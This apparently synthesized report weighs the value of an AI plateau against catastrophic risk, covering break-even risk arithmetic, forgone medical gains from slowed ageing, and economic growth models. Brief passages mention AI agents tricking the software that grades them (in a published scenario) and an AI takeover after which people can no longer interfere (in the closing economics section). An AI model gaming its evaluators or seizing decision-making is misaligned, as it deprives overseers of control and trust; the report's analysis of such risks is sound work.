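# The value of an AI plateau: forgone benefits against lower catastrophic risk

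## What an AI plateau is and how its value can be measured

An AI plateau is a lasting state in which artificial intelligence stays below the transformative level. People still use AI systems, perhaps very good ones, but no system can do essentially all economically valuable work, and AI changes society less than the industrial revolution did. The alternative is the transformative path, on which someone builds AI that reaches that level. This path might lead to longer lives, far greater wealth and faster science. It might also end in catastrophe through misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend) or power concentration (a small group gaining lasting control over a country or the world). On a plateau, humanity gives up many of the possible gains and avoids some of the danger. Whether this is worthwhile depends heavily on what one compares the plateau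 with and whose lives one counts.

In late 2026 a plateau was hypothetical. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, found that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*; RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI).

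### Level, cause and duration

The plateau level is the capability at which AI stops improving, and it determines which benefits and dangers remain. A common measure of capability is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, describes a "Progress Stalls" scenario in which the AI of 2030 closely resembles that of 2025 and handles software tasks of about four hours. AI passed that level almost immediately. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a foresight study by the UK Government Office for Science, puts the horizon at 12 hours by February 2026, up from about 4 minutes in March 2024. In May 2026, METR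 warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A plateau at the level of late 2026 would therefore leave very capable systems in use.

However, no single number captures the level of AI capability. In the stalled future that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the same systems that can do four-hour software tasks can do only four-minute web navigation tasks. METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, so a long time horizon does not show that AI can take over whole jobs. We therefore can't determine the threshold for transformative AI from time horizons alone.

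The distinction by cause comes from *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. The paper starts from a two-step argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either step fails. The first step fails in a technical plateau, where scientific barriers stop progress, or in a cultural plateau, where humanity bans the research. "Enforced plateau" is a slightly broader term than "cultural plateau" because it includes treaties and a shared refusal to go further. The second step fails if powerful AI exists but does not destroy humanity, either because the systems' goals do not lead them to do so (alignment) or because people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight).

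Cappelen and colleagues use a different threshold from the economic one. By "extremely powerful" they mean able to threaten human survival, and they speak of a technical plateau only where AI is too weak to destroy humanity, either on its own or in the hands of terrorists. An AI that could help design a pandemic but could not run a company would fall short of the transformative level but might still cross their threshold, so a plateau in the economic sense is not necessarily safe.

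An enforced plateau can also be set at very different levels. The mildest ban that Cappelen and colleagues consider permits current systems and forbids artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human ability across the board, though they worry that the line would be fuzzy. A more radical ban would cover all machine learning. The most radical would outlaw artificial computation, for example by prohibiting programming languages. Stricter bans keep humanity further from the danger, but they also take away benefits that people already enjoy. Unlike a technical plateau, an enforced one has to be upheld, whether through treaties like those on chemical weapons, taboos like the one on human cloning, or controls on specialised chips.

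In practice, the causes overlap. As Cappelen and colleagues note, science needs investment, talent and suitable norms as well as true facts about algorithms, so a stall caused by lack of money does not fit neatly under either heading. Hobbs and colleagues allow for several causes at once: hard limits on existing methods, a collapse in investment, public caution, and policy that stalls development on purpose or by accident. The value of a plateau probably depends less on how progress stopped than on whether anyone could restart it.

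The value of a plateau also depends on how long it lasts. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity survives for a few thousand years, so they need a ban that holds for that long. As precedents, they cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and nuclear accidents, which held back the building of reactors, but neither has yet affected a technology for a thousand years. They also see strong pressures against a ban, because governments and companies want the benefits and each has reason to fear that a rival will go on if it stops. A plateau with technical causes can also be lasting or temporary. Hobbs and colleagues compare a stall in AI to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots because of physical limits. The Government Office for Science, looking ahead to 2040, considers the possibility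 that a slowdown pushes developers towards new designs and a sudden breakthrough surprises institutions that had grown used to slow progress. A temporary plateau like this postpones both the benefits and the risk, so one has to value it differently from a permanent plateau.

### One published plateau

The "Plateau" scenario in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, shows how these features could develop. It makes four assumptions. Extra computing power brings sharply diminishing returns once developers have used up the good data on the internet. AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, lose track of long tasks and learn to trick the software that grades them. Businesses take years to fit AI into complicated work. Investors lose patience. In the scenario, progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. That did not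 happen, so the scenario is now useful as an illustration rather than a forecast.

It has two endings. In the first, "A bright winter", the leading company trains a model with five times more computing power than any previous public model and gets only modest gains. AI shares collapse, but the tools stay cheap and useful, doctors learn to cross-check AI diagnoses, and nobody uses AI to make a new bioweapon. In the second, "Decentralised mayhem", the same training run succeeds. A rival soon releases a comparable model that anyone can download, a research collective removes its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking overwhelms small firms and local governments. Neither ending involves transformative AI. They differ in who has access to the AI and, modestly, in how capable it is, yet most readers would value them very differently.

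### Compared with what?

A plateau has value only relative to some other future, and it is easy to slide between three baselines without noticing.

How good a plateau looks depends on what it is compared with. It tends to look good next to today's world, because businesses, hospitals and laboratories are still learning to use the AI they have. It looks like an enormous loss next to the best transformative future, in which everything goes right. It can also be compared with the transformative path as a whole, with each outcome, good or bad, weighted by its probability.

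The value of a plateau depends on what it is compared with, as an example with made-up numbers shows. If catastrophe scores 0, today's world 0.85, the plateau 0.9 and the best future 1, the plateau is 0.05 better than today and 0.1 worse than the best future. If the transformative path carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and otherwise leads to the best future, its expected value is 0.8, so the plateau is 0.1 better than that path.

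The third baseline is the right one for anyone deciding whether to enforce a plateau, because neither a frozen present nor guaranteed success is available. Bostrom (2026) makes a related point about the present in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He likens developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which a player can survive by refusing to play. People alive today will age and die on a plateau unless medicine advances without transformative AI, and a fair comparison has to include that.

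With a technical plateau there is nothing to decide, so comparing the forgone benefits with the lower catastrophic risk only helps us judge whether the plateau is good or bad.

### Break-even risk

The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which the transformative path and the plateau have equal expected value. In the simplest version the path has two possible outcomes, catastrophe (scored 0) and success (scored 1), and the plateau scores *v*, somewhere in between. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected value of the path is

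*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − *p*.

The gamble is worth taking if 1 − *p* is greater than *v*, so the break-even risk is *p* = 1 − *v*.

If a plateau would be nearly as good as success, with *v* = 0.9, the gamble is worth taking only if the risk is below 10 percent. If a plateau would have only a hundredth of the value of success, with *v* = 0.01, the gamble is worth taking at any risk below 99 percent. Many people will find that second result absurd. They may doubt that any future could be a hundred times as good as a comfortable plateau, or think that expected value is the wrong guide when everything is at stake. Either objection is open to them, but the result does follow from the score. Published break-even figures vary about as widely, from the "few percent" of *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* to the high probabilities that Bostrom finds are often worth accepting.

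Three details of the set-up can shift the result a good deal.

Whether catastrophe should score 0 depends on what counts as one. Cappelen and colleagues include extinction, a drastic and lasting population decline, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political control but people still run their own lives. If the bad outcome scores *c* instead of 0, the break-even risk becomes (1 − *v*) / (1 − *c*). With *v* = 0.9, scoring the bad outcome at 0.5 raises the break-even risk from 10 to 20 percent, while scoring it at −1, worse than extinction, lowers it to 5 percent.

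Catastrophe is still possible during a plateau, for example from nuclear war, pandemics or the misuse of existing AI. If its probability is *q*, the plateau's expected value falls to (1 − *q*) × *v*. At *v* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.05, the expected value is 0.855, so the break-even risk rises to 14.5 percent.

Finally, *p* has to be the risk *given that* someone builds transformative AI. Overall forecasts of doom include the chance that nobody ever does. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a moderate optimist who gives each of their four routes to survival a 50 percent chance of working if the earlier ones have failed. The overall risk is then 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. But two of those routes are plateaus, in which nobody builds transformative AI, so the risk if someone does build it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. A person with a break-even risk of 10 percent who used the overall figure would take the gamble,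 even though the relevant risk is above their limit.

### Time, wealth and whose lives count

Everything now depends on *v*, and there is no instrument for measuring it. Economists and philosophers build it up from a few basic concepts.

A hazard rate is the yearly probability of a disaster or death for those who have survived so far. Building transformative AI is mostly a one-time risk, while a plateau carries a hazard every year, and small yearly hazards add up. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century but only about a 5 percent chance of lasting three thousand years. A plateau that looks safe over one lifetime may not be safe over the span Cappelen and colleagues consider.

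Discounting means giving less weight to benefits that come later. People do it because they are impatient, because they may not live to see the benefit, or because they expect future people to be richer and to need it less. At 3 percent a year, a benefit fifty years away counts for a little under a quarter of the same benefit now. The rate matters most for a temporary plateau. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent, and the waiting years have no value in themselves. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 80 to 90 percent, so the pause is worthwhile as long as the delayed benefits keep more than 89 percent of their value. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the pause can last about four years, and at 1 percent about twelve.

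In the economic models, risk aversion measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. This is linked to the everyday sense of disliking gambles, because someone who would gain little from a second fortune has little reason to risk the first. Suppose people on a plateau have 16 times the income at which life is only just worth living, and success would multiply their income by another 16. With these incomes fixed, the break-even risk depends on how fast extra income loses value. If every extra dollar is worth the same, the plateau has about 6 percent of the value of success, so *v* is about 0.06 and the break-even risk is 94 percent. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of value, *v* is 0.5 and the break-even risk is 50 percent, because the plateau is four doublings above the starting level and success is eight. If each doubling adds half as much value as the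 one before, *v* is about 0.94 and the break-even risk is 6 percent. Longer or healthier lives could change these results, since extra years may not lose value as extra income does.

The value of a plateau also depends on which lives count morally. On a person-affecting view, an outcome's value depends on how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the absence of later generations is not a further loss. On a totalist view, value is the sum of wellbeing over all lives, including lives that might never begin, so extinction and a permanent plateau can both mean losing a vast future. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and he stresses in the forum version that any overall verdict would also have to include the impersonal considerations he sets aside there.

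The two views differ most clearly over duration. For a totalist who does not discount the future, a fifty-year pause that makes success noticeably more likely sacrifices little, because the future at stake is so long. A permanent plateau, however, may be close to the worst possible outcome, and Bostrom has elsewhere classed permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. On a person-affecting view, a fifty-year pause already deprives many people alive today of their chance at whatever transformative medicine would have brought, and for most of them it would be about as bad as a permanent one.

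## Medical gains that a plateau would delay or lose

About 61 million people died in 2023, or roughly 167,000 a day, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *The top 10 causes of death* (2026). Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart muscle, killed 9.5 million of them. Stroke killed 6.8 million, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease 3.6 million, infections of the lower airways 2.7 million, dementia 2.1 million, diabetes 2.0 million and lung cancer 1.8 million. The figures for individual causes are uncertain because WHO estimates that countries reported a cause for only about a third of these deaths.

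Most of the leading causes of death are chronic diseases of later life, but in low-income countries, seven of the top ten are communicable diseases. Malaria, tuberculosis and HIV are still among them, although doctors can treat all three.

Only part of the toll should be attributed to a plateau. Medicine can reduce the toll by applying what doctors already know, by curing particular diseases, or by slowing or reversing ageing. These gains differ greatly in size and in how much they depend on better AI.

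### Better care with existing knowledge

Existing treatments have already achieved a lot and could do much more. Deaths from HIV and AIDS have fallen by 62 percent since 2000, and deaths from diarrhoeal diseases in low-income countries have fallen by about half. *Economic effects of healthy ageing* cites an estimate that the most efficient package of measures against chronic disease could prevent 39 million deaths in low- and middle-income countries between 2023 and 2030, at an extra cost of $140 billion. That is about $3,600 per death prevented. It would prevent nearly 5 million deaths a year, or 8 percent of deaths worldwide.

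Richer regions could also prevent more avoidable deaths. The newer member states of the European Union would gain 4 years of life expectancy for men and 1.7 for women if their rates of avoidable death fell to the average of the older members, according to *The contribution of avoidable mortality to life expectancy differences and lifespan disparities*. About half of that gain would come from fewer deaths from heart disease and stroke.

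*Forecasting the effects of smoking prevalence scenarios on years of life lost* puts global life expectancy in 2050 at 76.1 years for men and 80.6 for women, up from 71.1 and 76.2 in 2022. If everyone had stopped smoking in 2023, men would gain a further 1.5 years and women 0.4. The forecast extends existing trends, so it is a reasonable baseline for a plateau. Most of these gains come from clinics, money and tobacco laws, which would all still be available under a plateau.

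### Why curing one disease adds only a few years

An American born around 2000 had a 31 percent chance of dying of heart disease and a 22 percent chance of dying of cancer. *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013), an official statistical report, estimates that eliminating either disease would have raised life expectancy only modestly, by almost 4 years for heart disease and a little over 3 for cancer.

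The reason is that death rates rise exponentially with age. Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, fit US data with a curve on which the yearly death rate at age *a* is

*μ*(*a*) = *μ*₀ × e^(0.0966*a*),

so that it doubles about every seven years. Suppose a cure removes a disease that causes a share *s* of deaths at every age. The death rate falls to (1 − *s*) × *μ*(*a*), which is the rate that people *x* years younger used to face, where

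*x* = −ln(1 − *s*) / 0.0966.

For heart disease, with *s* = 0.31, this gives 3.8 years, very close to the official estimate. For cancer it gives 2.6 years, which is somewhat too low, mainly because cancer tends to kill at younger ages than heart disease. Even halving the death rate from every cause would add only about seven years, because someone saved from a heart attack at 80 still has the brain, kidneys and immune system of an 80-year-old and soon develops another serious health problem.

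Between 2000 and 2019, age-adjusted US death rates fell by 37 percent for heart disease and 27 percent for cancer, but life expectancy rose by only 1.9 years (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026, *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*). The formula predicts a gain of about two years from declines of that size, though other causes of death also changed over the period.

Curing diseases together adds more to life expectancy than the sum of the separate gains, because each cure leaves more people alive to benefit from the others. On the same curve, curing both heart disease and cancer adds 7.8 years, while the separate gains total 6.4. *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* puts the gain from eliminating all ageing-related diseases at 17.4 years, which would raise global life expectancy above 90. Eliminating all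 the diseases whose burden peaks in infancy would add 3.3 years.

### What slower ageing would add

Slowing ageing makes the death rate rise more slowly with age. Scott and colleagues model this by multiplying a person's age by a constant *δ*, so that with *δ* = 0.9 a 70-year-old has the body and death rate of a 63-year-old. On their US mortality curve, ageing 10 percent more slowly from birth adds about 7.5 years of life expectancy, roughly twice as much as curing heart disease. Ageing 20 percent more slowly adds about 17 years, comparable to the worldwide gain from eliminating every ageing-related disease. If ageing stopped, the death rate would no longer rise with age, and Bostrom uses this assumption to estimate a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

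The benefit depends heavily on when treatment starts. For someone already 50, the same 20 percent slowdown adds only about 5 years. A drug that becomes available late in a person's life therefore helps them much less than one available early, unless it can reverse damage as well as slow it.

Without slower ageing, life expectancy may not rise much further. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC) found that it has risen by only six and a half years since 1990 in the world's longest-lived populations, according to UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. Farrelly (2024), in *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*, quotes their conclusion that survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15 percent for women and 5 percent for men, and that radical life extension is implausible this century unless ageing can be markedly slowed.

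Demographers have been wrong about such limits before. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* notes that many experts in the 1960s thought mortality had little further to fall, just before advances against heart disease and stroke reduced it substantially. Life expectancy is still rising in regions of northern Italy, Spain and Switzerland. But the arithmetic above gives Olshansky's argument considerable support, because another advance on that scale against one group of diseases would probably add years rather than decades to life expectancy.

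### What longer and healthier lives are worth

Scott and colleagues put a money value on these gains using the value of a statistical life, a measure governments use to assess safety rules. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,150 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $11.5 million to prevent one expected death. This is the model's average value for Americans between 25 and 65.

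In simplified form, the value of life at age *a* is the sum, over all later ages *t*, of

*v*(*t*) × *S*(*t*, *a*) / (1 + *r*)^(*t* − *a*),

where *v*(*t*) is the value of a year lived at age *t*, *S* is the chance of surviving from *a* to *t*, and *r* is the interest rate. The value of a year depends on health, consumption and leisure, so people gain from longer survival and also from being well enough to enjoy it. The most they would pay for a medical advance is the amount by which it raises this sum.

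The model includes several cases named after fictional characters. In the Struldbrugg case, from *Gulliver's Travels*, people live long lives in worsening health. In the Dorian Gray case, they stay healthy but die at the usual time. In the Peter Pan case, they age slowly or not at all, so both health and survival improve.

| Case | What changes | Value of the first one-year gain to a 40-year-old |
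|---|---|---|
| Struldbrugg | Longer lifespan, with health declining as now | $199,400 |
| Dorian Gray | One more year of healthy life expectancy, same length of life | $429,700 |
| Peter Pan | Slower ageing that adds one year of life expectancy | $333,900 |

The Dorian Gray figure is for a full extra year of health, while the Peter Pan figure is for an extra year of life with some improvement in health along the way, so it is more informative to compare Peter Pan with Struldbrugg. By the thirtieth extra year, the value of another year has fallen by 63 percent if health declines as it does now (Struldbrugg), but by only 43 percent if ageing slows (Peter Pan). Better health and longer life each make the other more valuable. Scott and colleagues also model a single reversal of ageing at 65, which is worth $103,500 to a newborn for a one-year gain, compared with $178,700 for slowing ageing throughout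 adult life.

Slowing aging enough to add one year of life expectancy would be worth $37.6 trillion to the United States, and adding ten years would be worth $366.8 trillion. About four fifths of the larger sum goes to people who were alive in 2017, the base year, and the rest to people not yet born. At 2 percent interest, the ten-year gain is equivalent to $7.2 trillion a year, about a third of US output in 2019. On these assumptions, each year of delay would cost Americans roughly the same amount.

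These estimates are very large and sensitive to the model's set-up. An earlier study valued a slowdown in ageing that adds 2.2 years of life at $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51, while the closest case in Scott and colleagues' main results is worth $75 trillion across all ages. When they restrict their calculation to people over 50 and match the earlier discount rate and value of life, they get $21 trillion. They attribute the remaining threefold gap to timing, because the earlier model phases the improvement in and theirs delivers it at once. Scott and colleagues also leave out income inequality, which affects who could buy an expensive treatment. Austad and colleagues suspect that confidence in any projection of the economic effects of anti-ageing drugs is misplaced.

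The Peter Pan case also assumes that whatever slows the rise in mortality preserves health. But in nematode worms, treatments that flattened the rise in death rates did so by prolonging the frail period at the end of life in the longest-lived worms, as Zhang and Gems (2026) found in *Slowed Gompertzian ageing in long-lived C. elegans results from expansion of decrepitude*. If human treatments worked that way, their value would be closer to the Struldbrugg figures. The evidence from mammals is more encouraging, since Austad and colleagues know of no intervention that lengthened life without also lengthening healthy life. But laboratories have to euthanize visibly ill rodents, so rodent studies can't show whether the final illness gets longer too.

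### The case that these gains need transformative AI

The best-known argument for a huge medical gain from AI is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, directs laboratory equipment, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would very likely be transformative. He predicts that it would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

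He acknowledges that intelligence doesn't solve everything, because cells and animals grow at their own pace, good data is scarce, living systems are complicated, and laws and ethics limit experiments on people. But he argues that these obstacles slow biology less than they seem to because, by his estimate, a small number of discoveries (about one a year) drive more than half of its progress. These include the gene-editing method CRISPR, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines.

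Amodei gives several reasons to think that more intelligence would raise this rate at least tenfold. The same few researchers often make discovery after discovery, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could have come sooner. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Successful projects often started small, so money was not the main constraint. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel. But he doubts a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

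The argument is serious, but its evidence is suggestive at best. Discoveries tend to look overdue in hindsight, and a 25-year gap may be due as much to a lack of data or instruments as to a lack of insight. Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess.

His most striking prediction, a human lifespan of 150 years, is the weakest. He notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. But he acknowledges that the earlier doubling came largely from saving children. A child saved from infection gains most of a lifetime, and medicine can't add that many years by treating 80-year-olds. On Scott and colleagues' curve, a life expectancy of 150 would require people to age at a little under half the present speed from birth.

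Amodei measures the gain by what human biologists would otherwise achieve over 50 to 100 years. If they would achieve it, a plateau would delay these cures by some decades but not prevent them.

### What AI below the transformative level can do

During a plateau, researchers could also keep using current AI, which already contributes to drug discovery. The company Insilico Medicine, for example, used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and has tested it in patients.

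AI can also predict the shapes of proteins (AlphaFold) and design new ones that bind to a chosen target (AlphaProteo). Amodei cites both as a proof of principle for his argument, but they are narrow tools that already existed when he wrote, so a plateau would not take them away. Binding to a target is only an early step towards a drug, and most candidates fail later. Still, if AI permanently stopped improving at its late-2026 level, laboratories would probably need years to make full use of it.

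Ageing research uses much simpler tools. The US Interventions Testing Program has found 14 drugs or combinations that lengthen life in at least one sex of mice. It tests them in genetically varied mice at three separate sites. Rapamycin, an existing medicine, raises median lifespan by 23 percent in males and 26 percent in females, and adding the diabetes drug acarbose brings the gain in males to 29 percent. Most of the successful drugs work even when treatment begins in late middle age. However, nine of the 14 help only males, and nobody has proved that any drug slows ageing in humans.

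Only about 15 percent of the substances that the programme tests lengthen life at the first dose tried. Austad and colleagues describe a machine-learning method that could raise this share. Researchers trained a model on blood samples from untreated mice and from mice on four of five treatments known to slow ageing, then used it to predict the effect of the fifth. When trained on males, the model correctly predicted longer life for each of the five in turn. The groups were small, and nobody knows whether the model can reliably reject drugs that don't work. But it is ordinary statistical software, far below the level of any plateau that people now discuss. Another group proposes using robots and AI to test a million treatments on worms for less than $5 million, though it is unclear how often drugs that work in worms also work in mice.

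### Trials and delivery slow both paths

A promising drug still has to go through clinical trials, whether a person or an AI discovered it. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it, so a drug that adds a few months of life requires a very large trial. Drugs with large effects can be approved faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, for example, in nine months. Amodei thinks that if AI found many such drugs, each could take about a year from start to finish.

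This is plausible for an infection or a fast-growing cancer, where doctors soon know whether a treatment has worked. Ageing is much harder, because even a strong drug may take decades to show its effect on lifespan. Austad and colleagues estimate that proving such a drug in people would take that long and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A shorter trial can recruit older volunteers and count new illnesses instead of deaths, but it tests only whether treatment works late in life.

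Sometimes the obstacle to medical progress is money rather than science. For nearly a decade, researchers have been trying to run a trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, against several diseases of old age at once. They agreed with the US regulator on how to measure success but have not found the $50 million they need, perhaps because nobody stands to profit from a drug whose patent has expired. Scott and colleagues calculate that metformin could add 2.9 years to life expectancy at birth, even if people started taking it at 75. This estimate relies on a study of older men with diabetes, and the mouse programme could not reproduce earlier reports that metformin lengthens life, so the true effect may be far smaller. Even so, the trial would cost very little compared with the possible benefit, and more intelligent AI would not by itself supply the money.

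Manufacturing and delivering a medicine then takes more time. Amodei is optimistic about this stage, observing that effective medicines usually reach patients once they exist. The millions of preventable deaths in poorer countries suggest that medicines can take a very long time to reach patients there. A transformative AI that made everyone much richer could shorten the delay, but it would start with the same shortage of clinics and trained staff.

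### Delay or permanent loss

The size of the medical loss therefore depends mostly on whether people can learn to treat ageing with plateau-level tools. Amodei disagrees with Austad and colleagues about much of the timetable, but both point to the lack of a reliable measure of how fast a person is ageing. With one, researchers could give several drugs to healthy middle-aged volunteers for a year and see which slowed ageing, instead of waiting decades to count deaths. Austad and colleagues propose 12 candidate measures, all from mice. However, a drug might improve the measure without slowing ageing, and checking this in humans requires long follow-up, with or without transformative AI.

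If such a measure proves reliable, most of the loss comes from delay. At Scott and colleagues' 2 percent interest rate, receiving a ten-year gain in life expectancy 20 years late would cost the United States $120 trillion, about a third of the $367 trillion it would lose if the gain never came. At the current rate, about 1.2 billion people worldwide would die during those 20 years, many of them too early to benefit.

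If ageing is too complicated for human scientists and plateau-level AI to control, the loss is permanent. Medicine could continue to improve, but even complete success against the diseases of old age would raise average life expectancy only to somewhere above 90. The mouse results suggest that ordinary research could slow ageing modestly. The evidence that people could halve its speed, or reverse it throughout the body, is much weaker, and those larger gains are the ones later generations would be most likely to lose forever under a permanent plateau.

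## Economic and scientific gains that a plateau would delay or lose

Outside medicine, a plateau would leave people with less income and knowledge. The size of the loss depends on how much faster the economy would grow with transformative AI. Forecasts of that difference range from about one percentage point a year to more than twenty.

### What AI below the transformative level adds

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) gives an early, low estimate. It calculates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on those tasks. If, for illustration, AI saved 15 percent on tasks that make up 4.4 percent of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.66 percent. Acemoglu expects total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, to rise by at most that much over ten years. Firms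 would also invest more, so he expects GDP to rise by 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*.

The rule is less controversial than its inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 but got a very different result from Acemoglu's. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the MIT Stone Center, attributes the difference to their inputs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts the Aghion and Bunel estimate at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, against about 0.07 for Acemoglu.

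Economists at the OECD also project much larger gains than Acemoglu does. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues base their estimate on how much AI improves performance on a task, what share of tasks it can speed up, and what share of firms use it in their core business. They put the improvement on a task at 30 percent, a figure taken from experiments with workers. They project that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain over a decade. Italy and Japan, with less finance and software and more manufacturing, would gain 0.2 to 0.8 points. At 1.3 points, AI would roughly match the computing boom of the 1990s, which added 1 to 1.5 points a year in the United States.

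These projections are close to forecasts for a plateau, because they assume that AI's abilities stay at the level of 2023 language models, with or without extra software built on top. A plateau at the level of late 2026 should bring larger gains than they project.

But more recent estimates are not clearly higher. Staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) expect fast adoption of AI to add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the euro area over the next decade, and slow adoption to add about half that (Stanciuc, 2026, *ECB’s Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity*). The ECB also finds that more than half of euro area workers use AI in their jobs and that the typical user saves about three hours a week. In a 38-hour week, that would free about 4 percent of all working time, roughly as much as the ECB expects fast adoption to add to productivity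 over ten years. Either users overestimate their savings or much of the saved time has not yet turned into extra output.

AI's measured effect on the economy so far is small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to simulate the years since 2024 with and without the boom in data centres. He finds that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money goes on imported equipment. Including the accompanying stock market boom brings the gain to about 0.6 percent. Both figures measure extra spending. Furman leaves productivity out of the simulation and calls the signs that it has improved "debatable and not large".

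A plateau could put this extra spending at risk, since investors would have less reason to build for more powerful AI. If the data centre boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, the same economic model predicts that US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after, an unpleasant slowdown but far short of a recession.

Other economists disagree about what the productivity data show. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, attributes the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes older than generative AI. The economist Ilian Mihov, quoted in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (Feng, 2026), calculates that total factor productivity fell in 2026. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma,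 2026) reports the view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that a "harvest phase" has started. This view relies on the J-curve, a pattern in which a new technology lowers measured productivity while firms spend time and money learning to use it, then raises it. The pattern is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test, because weak figures today are consistent with either a coming boom or no boom.

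### Why full automation could be different

In today's economy, people are the ingredient that nobody can quickly make more of. A company can buy ten times as many computers, but a country can't produce ten times as many engineers. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a simple model to show what would change if machines could do every task. They write the output of the economy as

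*Y* = *F*(*X*, *S*).

Here *X* is "hardware", everything that performs physical work, and *S* is "software", the thinking and information processing that directs it, whether in brains or computers. Hardware and software complement each other, so a lot of one is of little use without the other.

As long as some of the thinking requires people, human work sets the limit on software, and output is roughly

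*Y* ≈ *F*(*αK*, *γAhN*),

where *K* is the stock of machines and computers, *N* the number of people, *h* their average skill and *A* the level of technology. The terms *α* and *γ* are constants. If *K* doubles and nothing else changes, output less than doubles, and each further machine adds less than the one before. In the long run, income per person can grow only as fast as technology makes people more productive.

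If AI can do all the thinking, human and digital work simply add up:

*S* = *A*(*hN* + *ψχK*),

where *χK* is the amount of computing power and *ψ* the efficiency of the algorithms. As computers multiply, the digital term becomes so large that the human term hardly matters. Hardware and software then both grow with *K*, and output becomes roughly proportional to the number of machines:

*Y* ≈ *aK*,

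where *a* is the yearly output per unit of machinery. Doubling the machines now doubles output, and the economy can use the extra output to build still more machines.

If people reinvest a share *s* of output, each machine produces *a* times its own value a year, and a share *δ* of the machines wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate *sa* − *δ*. For example, if each machine produces half its own value a year, people reinvest 40 percent of output, and 10 percent of machines wear out, growth is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 10 percent a year. Growth doesn't slow down, because the return on a new machine stays the same however many there are. In an economy that still depends on human thinking, the same investment would steadily reduce output per machine until growth fell back to the pace of technological progress.

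Growiec and Prettner assume that the automated economy grows 20 to 30 percent a year, the rate at which computing power has historically grown, and they also test rates from 5 to 40 percent. They assume 1.75 percent growth for the economy that still depends on people.

Growiec and Prettner think that transformative AI alone is not enough for growth on this scale. The economy also depends on managing companies, governing and commanding armies, and if people keep these tasks, slow human decisions hold back everything else. The growth explosion would therefore happen only after an AI takeover, in which AI makes the key decisions and people can no longer interfere. If people stay in control of transformative AI, Growiec and Prettner expect faster growth than today, but no explosion.

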